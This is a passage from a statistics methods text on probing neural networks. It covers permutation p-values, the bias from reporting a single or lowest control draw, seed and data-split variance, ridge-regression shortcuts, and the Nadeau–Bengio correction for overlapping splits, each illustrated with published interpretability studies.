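If there are no ties, the real score is equally likely under the null hypothesis to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so b is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to B. A researcher who rejects when b/B ≤ α rejects for every b from 0 to ⌊Bα⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is ⌊Bα⌋ + 1 of the B + 1 possible values, so

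true error rate = (⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1).

With 20 controls and a threshold of 0.05, the true error rate is 2/21, or 0.095, nearly twice what the researcher intended. With 100 controls it is 6/101, or 0.059. With 99 it is exactly 0.05, because 99 × 0.05 is not a whole number. The error rate can exceed the threshold because an unbiased estimate can fall below the threshold when the true probability lies above it. The added 1 raises the estimate just enough to allow for this.

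The error is worst at strict thresholds. When no control reaches the real score, the p-value b/B is zero, which passes any threshold. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens with probability 1/(B + 1). Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none were related to the condition under study, and no correction for the number of tests could remove them.

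For the invented probe, b/B would be 5/99, or 0.051, instead of 0.06. Omitting the 1 has no advantage, because the valid formula needs no extra computation.

Phipson and Smyth also found that the formula can be slightly too cautious. Researchers usually draw shuffles independently, so a shuffle can repeat an earlier one or reproduce the true labels. Two groups of five items have only 252 possible arrangements. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the real score in a one-sided test, the exact p-value is 0.0080, and the formula gives 0.0099. With hundreds of independent items, there are so many arrangements that the difference is negligible.

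### The smallest possible p-value

Since b cannot be negative, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.05 with 19 controls, 0.01 with 99 and 0.001 with 999.

This matters most when B is small. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether probes can recognise categories of word meaning at 32 stages in the training of Pythia-160M. The study used 20 draws for each category and each type of randomised control, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, and a result had to beat every control to reach p ≤ 0.05. It also used a slightly looser criterion, the 95th percentile of the controls, interpolated between the two highest scores. With only 20 controls, a result can exceed that percentile even if one control beats it, in which case its p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095.

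A p-value at the floor also does not measure how far the real result lies above the controls. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, a probe that separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy participants scored an AUROC of 0.860. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUROC averaged 0.507, with a standard deviation of 0.114. None of the 100 shuffles reached the real score, so p = 1/101, or 0.0099. A real score of 0.990 would have given the same p-value. The Llama probe's p-value was the same at layer 20, where its balanced accuracy was 0.74, and at its best layer, where it was 0.866, so these p-values cannot be used to rank the layers.

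In a very small study, the number of possible label arrangements limits how small the p-value can be, however many draws are taken. Ronald Fisher described an experiment in which a woman tasted eight cups of tea and had to identify the four with the milk poured first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so the probability of guessing correctly is 1/70, or 0.014. For a retrained probe with eight participants, four in each class, the smallest possible p-value is higher. Swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the probe's accuracy, so two of the 70 arrangements always produce the real score, and the p-value cannot fall below 2/70, or 0.029. About 29 of 999 random shuffles would reproduce the true grouping, with or without the names swapped, and each would count toward the p-value.

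### The gap does not change the p-value

Researchers usually report the gap, but ranking gaps gives the same p-value as ranking raw scores, as the procedure above does. The average of the 99 controls is 0.520. Subtracting it from all 100 scores turns the probe's 0.560 into 0.040 and a control score of 0.565 into 0.045. Every score drops by the same amount, so the order, b and p stay the same.

Someone might object that c includes each control's own score but not the real one. The fair version compares every score with the average of the other B. If T is the total of all B + 1 scores, the difference for score i is

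Sᵢ − (T − Sᵢ)/B = ((B + 1)Sᵢ − T)/B.

T is the same for every i, so a higher score always gives a higher difference and the ranking is again unchanged. For the real result, this difference is the gap. Comparing the gap with differences between pairs of single controls would make it look less unusual than it is, because the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of one draw, here 0.035 instead of 0.025.

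The gap and the p-value therefore measure different things. The gap is an effect size, which measures how much better the probe did with the true labels or the trained network than with the control. It depends on the centre of the controls, which is not always at its theoretical value. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. On one dataset, shuffled labels gave an AUROC of 0.578, where guessing should give 0.500, so the real probe's 0.827 is an advantage of about 0.25 rather than 0.33. Evidence that this advantage is more than noise has to come from the spread of the controls.

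A classifier's score is often a poor guide to its p-value. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* reports 2,331 experiments with eight kinds of classifier on 65 two-class datasets. In 950 of them, the classifier had a middling F-score, a common measure of accuracy, of between 0.5 and 0.9. The p-value was 0.045 or less in 459 of these, which is strong evidence that the classifier had learned something, and above 0.2 in 471, which is little or no evidence. Only 20 fell in between.

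### Using a normal curve instead

A researcher could also describe the controls by their mean and standard deviation and assume that they follow a normal distribution. For the invented probe,

z = (0.560 − 0.520) / 0.025 = 1.6,

and a normal distribution exceeds its mean by 1.6 standard deviations or more with probability 0.055. This is close to the counted value of 0.06. It is a one-sided probability, like the counted one, because only a higher score than the controls' would support the claim about the probe.

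The calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as known, but both are estimates from a limited number of draws. The usual correction divides z by √(1 + 1/B) and replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails. With 99 controls, the correction barely changes the p-value, which becomes 0.057. With five controls with the same mean and standard deviation, the p-value would be 0.109, twice the uncorrected figure.

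Such corrections don't help if the controls are far from normally distributed. Suppose that 94 of the 99 controls average 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the other five score 0.620, perhaps because those shuffles happened to correlate with text length. The overall mean is still 0.520 and the standard deviation 0.025. A real score of 0.600 then has z = 3.2 and a normal p-value of 0.0007, but five controls score higher, so the counted p-value is 0.06. Accuracy near its maximum also has a lopsided distribution, because scores can fall much further than they can rise.

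Even a p-value that looks reasonable can depend mostly on the assumption of normality. For any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality limits the upper tail beyond z to at most 1/(1 + z²). For z = 1.6 that limit is 0.28, and assuming normality reduces it to 0.055.

On real data, the normal and counted p-values can differ moderately. In the EEG comparison of Alzheimer's disease with frontotemporal dementia, the score of 0.670 was 1.44 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled scores, which gives a normal p-value of 0.075. Nine shuffles scored at least as high, so the counted p-value is 10/101, or 0.099. With only 100 shuffles, that difference could be due to chance. The normal curve is most useful when the real score is well above every control, so the counted p-value is as small as the number of controls allows. The curve then gives a rough idea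 of how far below that minimum the p-value might be, but a plot of the control scores should come first.

### Why 0.06 is not the probability that chance produced the gap

Neither p = 0.06 nor the earlier p-value of 0.006 is the probability that the gap is a fluke. The American Statistical Association rejected that reading in a 2016 statement, whose principles Lytsy and colleagues summarise.

The chance that a result with p ≤ 0.06 is a fluke can be far higher than 6 per cent. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 properties, of which a network carries 100, and the test gives p ≤ 0.06 for half of those 100. It will also do so for about 6 per cent of the 900 properties that the network does not carry, which is 54. More than half of the 104 results with p ≤ 0.06 are then flukes. If the network carried 500 of the properties instead, there would be 250 genuine results and 30 flukes, so only about one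 in nine would be a fluke. The share of flukes therefore depends on how many of the tested properties the network carries and how well the test detects them, as well as on the threshold. The control draws contain no information about how many of the properties the network carries.

### Why each draw needs a new probe

The proof requires the real and control scores to come from the same procedure. A researcher could save time by keeping the probe trained on the true labels and shuffling only the labels used to score it. With one training set, one test set and independent items, this validly tests the narrower question of whether this particular probe's answers are related to the test labels. The proof no longer covers this shortcut under cross-validation, because each label also helps train the probes that are tested on other items. The saved predictions therefore depend on the true labels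 in a way that they don't depend on shuffled ones.

The risk is greatest when the pipeline selects features. Suppose a researcher uses all the labels to find the 20 dimensions, out of 8,192, that best separate the two classes, then cross-validates a probe on those 20. With so many dimensions, some will separate any labelling by luck, so the probe will beat guessing even if the labels are meaningless. If the controls reuse the 20 dimensions chosen for the true labels, that luck raises only the real result, which then looks significant even when there is no effect.

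*Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline*, which classifies diagnoses from measures of brain regions, avoids this. In each of 1,000 iterations, the researchers shuffled the diagnoses before any analysis, then ranked the regions again, selected the best and trained a new classifier. The controls could then benefit from lucky selection as much as the real result. The p-value stays valid in such a design even if the selection step leaks information about the test items, because the rank argument holds for any score. The leak would still inflate the accuracy, so the accuracy would be meaningful only in comparison with the controls.

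*Excess Separability* measured how leaving the probe fixed affects the false positive rate, using simulations where the null hypothesis was true. One method kept the trained probe and resampled the items at random to estimate the noise. At a nominal error rate of 0.05, it rejected the null hypothesis between 3.0 and 8.7 per cent of the time, depending on the simulated conditions. A permutation test that refitted the probe rejected it between 2.0 and 2.5 per cent of the time. Resampling items accounts for variation in which items are tested, but not for variation from fitting the probe.

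### A shortcut for ridge probes

Retraining becomes expensive when a study needs thousands of shuffles at every layer. For one type of linear probe, a researcher can get the predictions of every retrained probe without retraining any of them. Ridge regression codes the two classes as −1 and +1 and fits the labels by least squares, with a penalty λ on large weights. The weights have an exact formula,

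w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the training activations, one row per item, y holds the labels, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a held-out activation x is xᵀw. This is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weight on each label depends only on the activations and λ.

Shuffling changes the labels and leaves those weights alone. The researcher can therefore collect them, for all items and all folds of the cross-validation, in a single matrix Π. The out-of-fold predictions, meaning those for items that the probe did not train on, are then

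û = Πy.

Π has a zero wherever the row's item and the column's item belong to the same fold, so no item's own label contributes to its prediction. The researcher builds Π only once, and each shuffle then requires one multiplication of Π by the shuffled labels, which gives exactly the predictions a retrained probe would have made.

Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, reached the same saving by a different route. His method fits one model to all the data and then corrects its predictions. The matrix H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, where X now covers every item, turns the labels into fitted values ŷ = Hy. For the items in a test fold, the errors of a model that had never seen them are

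(I − H_test)⁻¹(y_test − ŷ_test),

where H_test is the part of H that belongs to those items. If the fold contains a single item, this is just a division. Suppose that the item's label is 1, its fitted value is 0.7 and its entry on the diagonal of H is 0.4. The ordinary error is 0.3, and the held-out error is 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so a model trained without the item would have predicted 0.5. H depends only on the activations, so it too remains the same for every shuffle. In Treder's tests the method was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining, depending on the ratio of features to items.

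*Excess Separability* reports that building Π took 6.51 seconds for two sets of 1,000 items with 2,048 activations per item. Each shuffle then took 1.19 milliseconds, so 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probes for every shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

The shortcut is exact only if nothing in Π depends on the labels. Standardising the activations meets this condition, but selecting dimensions by how well they separate the classes does not, and neither does building folds that contain equal shares of each class. *Excess Separability* describes its matrix as free of the labels, yet its protocol also chooses the penalty λ on inner splits of the training data. If that choice depends on how well the probe predicts the labels, a shuffled labelling might have led to a different λ, and reusing the matrix means the controls are run with a penalty tuned to the real labels.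 The researcher can avoid this by fixing λ in advance, or by storing matrices for a handful of candidate penalties and repeating the choice within each shuffle, which takes a few multiplications instead of one.

The saving applies to controls that change the labels, including random labels for each word type. A network with new random weights produces new activations, so every draw needs its own matrix.

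Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, has no such shortcut. Its predictions are not linear in the labels, and its weights have to be fitted iteratively for every shuffle. For data with many features, *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) uses ridge regression instead and computes its leave-one-out predictions without refitting. *Excess Separability* notes that ridge and logistic probes generally rank layers similarly, but treats this as still to be checked. A researcher who switches to ridge for speed has to use it for the real result as well, because the real and control scores must come from the same procedure.

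## What can go wrong when only one control draw is reported?

The standard definition of selectivity requires only one control draw to compute a gap. Barez and colleagues still use that definition in their 2026 review, with no term for how much either accuracy would vary. But a standard deviation needs at least two values, so one draw can't show how much the controls vary or whether the gap is unusual. Ranking the probe's result against the control doesn't help either, because with one control the p-value cannot fall below 0.5, however large the gap is.

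The invented probe scored 0.560, and its 99 controls averaged 0.520 with a standard deviation of 0.025. Suppose the researcher had drawn only one control, and that control scores are normally distributed. There is about a 5.5 per cent chance that the control would score 0.480 or lower, which is at least 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. The gap would then be at least 0.080, twice the average of 0.040. A control of 0.560 or higher is just as likely, and would leave no gap or a negative one. In 95 of 100 such studies, the gap would fall between −0.009 and 0.089.

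How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used linear probes on five versions of a vision-language model to predict the answer letter, A to D, for 191 questions about images. For the control, the researchers gave each question a fixed random letter. Selectivity was above 25 points for the activations from which the model produces its answer. It was below 10 points for an intermediate vector that the model feeds back to itself, and the researchers concluded that this vector carries no structure specific to the answer.

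Even a control that guesses at random among four letters varies from draw to draw. On 191 questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75/191), or about 3.1 points. A gap of 25 points is eight times that and would remain under almost any new labelling, but a gap of five points might double or disappear. If all five versions shared one labelling, as the description suggests, the same random error affects all five gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with five separate controls.

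### Choosing the lowest control

A report with one control draw also leaves open how many the researcher made. Suppose the researcher runs ten controls and publishes the one with the lowest score. The probability that a single normal draw lies above a point x, measured in standard deviations from the mean, is 1 − Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All ten draws lie above x with probability

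(1 − Φ(x))¹⁰,

which is therefore the probability that the lowest of them does. Averaging over this distribution puts the lowest draw 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. In the invented example that is 0.038, so the expected gap rises from 0.040 to about 0.078, although the probe has not changed.

| Controls run, with only the lowest reported | Average distance below the mean, in standard deviations | Expected gap | Chance of a gap of 0.080 or more |
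|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.054 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.069 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.078 | 43% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.087 | 68% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.103 | Over 99% |

The extra 0.038 can appear even if the probe has found nothing. If the real score were another draw from the control distribution, the average gap would be zero with a control picked at random and 0.038 with the lowest of ten. Reporting the lowest control would therefore be enough to produce a gap almost as large as the one in the example, and the real score would be higher than that control in ten out of eleven studies.

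Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the mirror image of this bias, which arises when researchers report a model's best score over several seeds. Across 1,965 datasets, reporting the best of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 seeds raised the AUROC of random forests by 0.012, 0.016, 0.021, 0.024 and 0.026, respectively. These figures closely match the normal calculation with a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Ten seeds produced more than half of the inflation seen with 100. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its training reaches the same solution from every seed. A logistic probe's control is still exposed to the bias, because each control draw changes the labels or the network, and the solution changes with them.

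Significance tests offer limited protection against reporting only the best runs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulated this practice with image classifiers, some of them trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the training data. The researchers had 500 runs at each of five noise levels, including zero, and the runs at each level differed only in their seed. They repeatedly drew ten runs at random, presented the best three as a "proposed method" and compared them with three other random runs. Because no real difference existed, a t-test with a threshold of 0.05 should have found a difference in about 50 of 1,000 simulations, but it found one in 141 to 191 of them. A cruder rule, which counted a difference whenever the ranges within one standard deviation of each average didn't overlap, found one in 345 to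 402.

### Selection without intent

Ordinary debugging can have much the same effect as running ten controls and hiding nine, which few researchers would do deliberately. A researcher who expects shuffled labels to score about 0.500 sees a control at 0.545, suspects a leak between training and test data, checks the code and runs the control again. The same researcher would accept a control at 0.495 and report it. Each rerun is reasonable, but this habit tends to discard high controls and keep low ones.

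In the invented example, suppose the researcher keeps rerunning the control until it scores below 0.520. This takes two draws on average and raises the expected gap to 0.060, more than deliberately choosing the lower of two controls would. Rerunning the control just once, and only if it scores above 0.545, still raises the expected gap to 0.046. The bias disappears if the researcher checks low controls as readily as high ones, reruns every control after fixing a bug, and otherwise keeps every score.

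*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers often tune the algorithm they favour more carefully than its competitors, so the algorithms are not compared under the same conditions. With a control, the imbalance is in how carefully researchers look for errors.

A researcher can also select a control without deliberately rerunning one. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of seeds in computer vision, warns that authors may inadvertently search for a lucky seed by tweaking their model. The same can happen with controls, because deleting a few duplicate items from a dataset changes which label each remaining item receives in a shuffle, even under the same seed number. A researcher who tries a dozen versions of the data and keeps the one with the largest gap has selected among a dozen control draws. Choosing the best layer also selects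 among control draws, as well as among the real scores.

Readers can seldom tell whether any of this happened. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classifies using a single fixed seed as risky, along with comparing models by varying only the seed. More than half of the 85 language-processing articles it examined contained a risky use. The results published in those articles could not rule out that favourable seeds were picked, though a risky use doesn't mean that they were.

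### A published control that was the highest of nine

One researcher has checked a published control draw against further draws. The experiment removed parts of a network and involved no probe, but its control also relied on a single draw. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a transformer layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model had to continue a repeated pattern by predicting token B after token A if B had followed A earlier in the text. Xu ablated the heads that seemed responsible, setting their output to zero, and measured how often the model still predicted the right token. The control ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

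Each control in the main results came from a single random choice of heads. Xu then repeated one version of it with eight more seeds on three language models. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Model | No heads ablated | Published control | Mean of eight further controls | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 8.20 | 0.65 to 28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.75 to 1.95 |
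| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.49 | 3.85 to 15.60 |

For Pythia 1B, the published control was higher than all eight new ones. Ablating the selected heads reduced accuracy to zero, so the gap between random and selected heads was 36.05 points with the published draw and 8.02 with the average of the eight new ones. Unlike with a probe, a higher control widens the gap here. For OLMo 1B, the published draw was the median, so a reader who relied on it would not have been misled.

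The 36.05 was a poor guide to the usual effect of ablating random heads, though it was probably not a measurement error, since ablating the same heads should give the same result. It also appeared to show that removing heads at random made the model nine times as accurate, which seemed to need an explanation. Xu ablated several suspect heads separately, then excluded them from the random set, and found no consistent mechanism.

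The eight new scores for Pythia also show why a mean and a standard deviation may not be enough. The highest score is 28.30, while the other seven average about 5.1, close to the accuracy of the intact model. Most random choices seem to change accuracy by a few points, but an occasional one raises it far more. A list of the scores would make this pattern obvious.

### Does a small effect make one draw safe?

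Xu recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction, but considers one seed adequate when the control stays close to the intact model's accuracy. Following this rule would have caught the Pythia result, but it means judging a draw's reliability from the draw itself.

The published control for OLMoE 1B-7B was 6.55, only 1.75 points above the intact model, so the rule would not have required more seeds. But another seed gave 15.60, more than three times the intact model's accuracy. The same could have happened with Pythia. If its first draw had been one of the lower scores, researchers would have had little reason to run more and would have missed the wide spread.

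A control close to its expected value is only weak evidence of a narrow spread, because wide distributions produce such values too. A control lands within 0.020 of its mean 58 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.025, and almost always if it is 0.005. One such control therefore favours the narrow distribution by less than two to one.

In Xu's main results, the single random control for a stricter selection of four heads in OLMoE lowered accuracy from 4.80 to 1.30. Xu suggests this happened because the layers involved contain many other heads that help with the task. That may be right, but the eight extra seeds covered a broader selection of heads, where the standard deviation was 3.49 points, about the size of this drop. If the spread is similar for four heads, one draw is not enough to tell whether the drop is due to Xu's explanation or to chance.

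One control draw is enough when the researcher already knows that the spread between draws is tiny compared with the gap. Jiang's control averages for each task varied by about 0.004 at most, while the real probes scored at least 0.5 higher. Almost any single draw would probably have supported the same conclusion, but it took repeated permutations to establish that.

### Averaging, showing and fixing the draws

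Averaging several controls makes the gap more stable. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed language models for geographical facts and averaged ten controls with shuffled targets. For the invented probe, averaging ten draws would reduce the standard deviation of the control figure from 0.025 to 0.025/√10, or about 0.008, and 95 per cent of the reported gaps would fall between about 0.025 and 0.055. Reporting only the average still leaves out the spread of the draws.

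Liétard and colleagues did not report the spread of their ten controls, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. They used a linear probe to predict the populations of countries from the representations of six models. GPT-2 had the largest error of the six, a mean squared error of 32,130, yet it also showed the largest improvement over its control, at 37 per cent. The researchers noticed that this was due to GPT-2's high control error, which averaged 51,171, compared with 17,810 to 31,174 for the other models. Without the spread, a reader cannot tell whether shuffled populations are always harder to fit from GPT-2's activations or whether one or two extreme shuffles raised the average.

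Publishing the whole distribution of control results lets readers see whether the main result is exceptional. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for copying a repeated list of words, then compared them with 1,000 random sets of five. Ablating the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on new examples. Ablating the random sets lowered it by 0.029 on average, and the middle 90 per cent of these reductions ranged from −0.033 to 0.113. None of the 1,000 random sets reached 0.412.

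In the same study, Huang also tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, and found a difference of 0.139 between the two effects. Random sets averaged 0.011, so a single control set near that average would have made the chosen heads look about twelve times as specific to copying. But the middle 90 per cent of the random sets ran from −0.130 to 0.163, which includes 0.139, and p was 0.078. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The 1,000 draws needed almost no extra computation, because Huang had already measured each head's effect and only had to average different sets of five.

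When the full list is too long to print, the number of draws, their mean and their standard deviation are a reasonable minimum. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives all three for every control. For example, a classifier that used only a prompt's words scored an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.515 ± 0.046 over twenty label shuffles. Noël also compared two controls for directions in activation space that supposedly show whether a model recognises a test. One shuffled the labels used to build the direction, and the other replaced the direction with a random one. The controls differed more in their spread than in their means, so Noël divided each gap by the standard deviation of its own control.

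Fixing the control's seed before seeing any results prevents researchers from choosing a draw based on its result. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) did this in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, a study of CRISPRi, which is a technique for turning down individual genes. They trained models to predict the strength of each gene's response from the frozen activations of Geneformer, a network pretrained on the gene activity of single cells. In the main control, they replaced the 768 activations with random numbers. Their written plan required them to use a set seed, make exactly one draw for each part of the data, and never change a seed because a result looked unusual. The plan was internal, so outsiders have to rely on the authors' record of when they made each decision.

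The activations accounted for 15.0 per cent of the variation in the outcome, while the random numbers scored −1.5 per cent, worse than always predicting the average. The gap was 0.1645, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1375 to 0.1920. Shoeibi and Yousefi computed the interval by resampling the test rows while keeping the one trained control model. Because every row had its own random numbers, resampling rows captures some of the variation between control draws, but not the variation from training on different random numbers. A gap this large would probably remain with more draws, though Shoeibi and Yousefi did not measure how much it would change.

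Shoeibi and Yousefi acknowledge that their result depends on the single control draw. They declined to add more draws because they would have had to choose how many to run and how to combine them after seeing the results. That was a sound reason not to add draws to a finished study, but researchers planning a new one can avoid this problem by listing 99 seeds in their plan instead of one and committing to publish every score.

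## How much do random seeds and data splits move the gap?

The 99 control draws show how much the control's score changes when the researcher randomises the labels or weights again. The real score of 0.560 could also have been different, because it depends on one test set, one training set, one training run of the probe and one network. The claim determines which of these a researcher has to vary.

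| Source of variation | How to measure it | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Score the same probe on other items | The probe would do as well on new items of the same kind |
| Training items and split | Train on other items and test on the rest | Someone who collected similar data would find a similar gap |
| Probe initialisation and data order | Retrain the probe on the same data with new seeds | The gap does not come from one lucky training run |
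| Pretraining seed of the network | Train the whole network again | The gap is typical of this architecture and training method |

### Many probe seeds on one split

Retraining a probe with a new seed changes its starting weights and the order of its training items. If a researcher averages m such runs on the same data, the variance of the average is

σ²_data + σ²_seed / m,

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between seeds and σ_data is the standard deviation due to the choice of data. More seeds reduce only the second term. Suppose the invented probe has a σ_seed of 0.010, and that its test items alone contribute the 0.016 calculated earlier. The standard deviation of its score is then 0.019 with one seed and still 0.016 with 100. A standard error computed from the 100 seeds alone would be 0.010/√100, or 0.001, which is sixteen times too small for a claim about new data.

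Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether language models carry the understood subject of a verb. In "John promised Mary to leave", the person leaving is John, but after "told" it would be Mary. They had 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, and trained linear probes on all but one sentence at a time, testing on the one left out. They repeated this with three seeds. These are the accuracies for four of their seven models:

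| Model | Seed 1729 | Seed 2718 | Seed 3141 | Published standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 0.604 | 0.479 | 0.625 | 0.064 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.646 | 0.604 | 0.729 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.896 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.000 |

The first row corresponds to 29, 23 and 30 correct answers out of 48. The published standard deviations use the number of seeds as the divisor. The usual estimate uses one less, which matters with only three seeds. It gives 0.079 for the first row.

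The study's main comparison uses seed 1729 and subtracts the model's own accuracy on questions about the same sentences from the probe's accuracy. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, this gap is 0.604 − 0.562 = 0.042, or two sentences. With the probe's three-seed average accuracy of 0.569, the gap shrinks to 0.007, less than one sentence. Lu and colleagues conclude that variation in probe training does not explain their gaps. That is reasonable for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, whose gap is 0.323, but the gap for Gemma-4 E4B Base is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds.

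In the Llama row, by contrast, all three seeds gave an accuracy of 0.625, so the standard deviation across seeds is zero. But with 48 independent sentences, the standard error is about 0.070, so another 48 could easily have given 0.550 or 0.700. Running more seeds on the same sentences would not reveal this variation.

These probes are logistic regressions, whose results vary between seeds only if training stops too early or there is no unique best solution. Lu and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 passes with no penalty on large weights. They also had far more activations per sentence than sentences, so many different sets of weights could fit the training data perfectly. The starting weights probably influenced which of these sets training reached. Penalizing large weights and training until the solution stops changing would remove most of this variation.

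Scores can also shift between runs in much larger studies. Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single weight matrix, to predict grammatical dependencies from ELMo's first layer. They report its accuracy as 89.0 per cent in one table and 89.7 in another, both with default settings. Both results use the same development set, so the choice of test items cannot explain the difference, which may come from the training seed or an unreported change in the settings. The 0.7-point difference is small relative to the accuracy, but it is about a tenth of the probe's selectivity, which was 6.6 in the first table.

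Probe studies still commonly use three seeds. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 language models to detect properties such as false statements and harmful requests. They used three seeds for each combination of dataset, model, probe type and number of labels, and a fixed test set of 36,000 items per dataset. With that many independent items, an accuracy of 0.900 would have a standard error below 0.002, so the choice of test items adds little uncertainty. For linear probes, they also chose the layer separately for each seed, so the differences between seeds include the effect of any change in layer, which a study with a fixed layer would not measure.

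### Keeping the best of 100 seeds

Some researchers use the variation between seeds to find a better probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds, kept the probe with the lowest validation error, and reported its error on separate test data. Because the test data did not influence the choice, this avoids the bias of reporting the best test score.

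Choosing a seed this way helped only a little. Compared with the seed with the median validation error, the chosen seed lowered a weighted test error by 0.008 on average across probe types, and by 0.003 for the median type. The type of probe mattered far more. At the median seed, the error was 0.064 for the ordinary linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. The seed that performed best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, but researchers could not have identified it without the test data.

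Choosing a seed adds variance, because a repeat of the study would train 100 other probes and keep a different one. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate such variance, imitates a repeat of the study by drawing from the observed results with replacement. It works badly here because the chosen seed is in about 63 per cent of the resamples and is chosen again in each of those, so they all give the same test error.

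Kramár and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth, continuous distribution to the pairs of validation and test errors. They then drew a new set of pairs from it, picked the one with the lowest validation error and recorded its test error. They repeated this 20,000 times and used the middle 95 per cent of the recorded errors as the error bar.

This error bar covers the choice of seed but treats the test set as fixed. The study also ran a language model once as a classifier, without randomness, and the error bar for that result covers only the choice of test items. The chart shows both kinds of bar, so whether they overlap is a poor guide to whether the methods differ. The selected probe beat the ordinary linear probe in every resample and beat a design found by automated search in 51 per cent of them. These figures also describe only what new seeds would do on the same test data.

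If the real probe is the best of 100 seeds, each control also has to be the best of 100, or the gap will include the benefit of picking the best seed.

### Why scores from overlapping splits are correlated

Researchers often measure the effect of the training data by dividing the data at random several times and training a new probe on each split. Suppose the invented study has 5,000 items and uses ten splits, each with 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items. Any two splits share, on average, 3,200 training items and 200 test items.

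The shared test items produce similar scores because an item that is hard for one probe is usually hard for another. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) shows that errors on different items are also correlated, for two reasons. Probes trained on some of the same items tend to make similar mistakes. An item can also be in the test set of one split and the training set of another. If it is mislabeled, it counts as an error in the first split and makes the probe slightly worse in the second.

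All ten scores also depend on the same 5,000 items. If these items are unusually easy, every split will give a high score, and the agreement between splits will make the average look more precise than it is. The ordinary standard error, S/√J, where J is the number of splits and S² is the sample variance of their scores, is valid only if the scores are independent.

### The correction for overlapping splits

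Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a better estimate. Suppose that each split's score has variance V and that any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average = V(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J),

expected value of S² = V(1 − ρ).

Correlation therefore causes two errors. It raises the variance of the average and lowers the observed variance between splits. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor by which to multiply S²:

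1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

The true ρ is unknown and difficult to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that the error on an item depends on the item and on the size of the training set, but not on which items are in that set. The correlation is then the share of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_train + n_test), and the corrected variance of the average is

(1/J + n_test/n_train) S².

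For ten 80/20 splits, 1/J is 0.10 and n_test/n_train is 0.25, so the factor rises from 0.10 to 0.35 and the standard error is 1.87 times as large (√3.5). If the ten gaps in the invented study have a standard deviation of 0.020, the standard error of their average is 0.0118 instead of 0.0063.

Adding splits reduces only the 1/J term. With 1,000 splits, the uncorrected factor falls to 0.001, which would make almost any difference look significant, but the corrected factor is still 0.251. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) uses this correction to compare models that predict people's cognitive scores from brain scans. It notes that only more subjects, not more repeats of cross-validation on the same subjects, can raise the test statistic substantially.

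A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows how much the correction can change a conclusion. Two algorithms differ by 0.025 on average over 50 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.040, and each split uses a tenth of the data for testing. The correction raises the standard error from 0.0057 to 0.0145, which lowers t from 4.42 to 1.73 and raises p from 0.000055 to 0.091.

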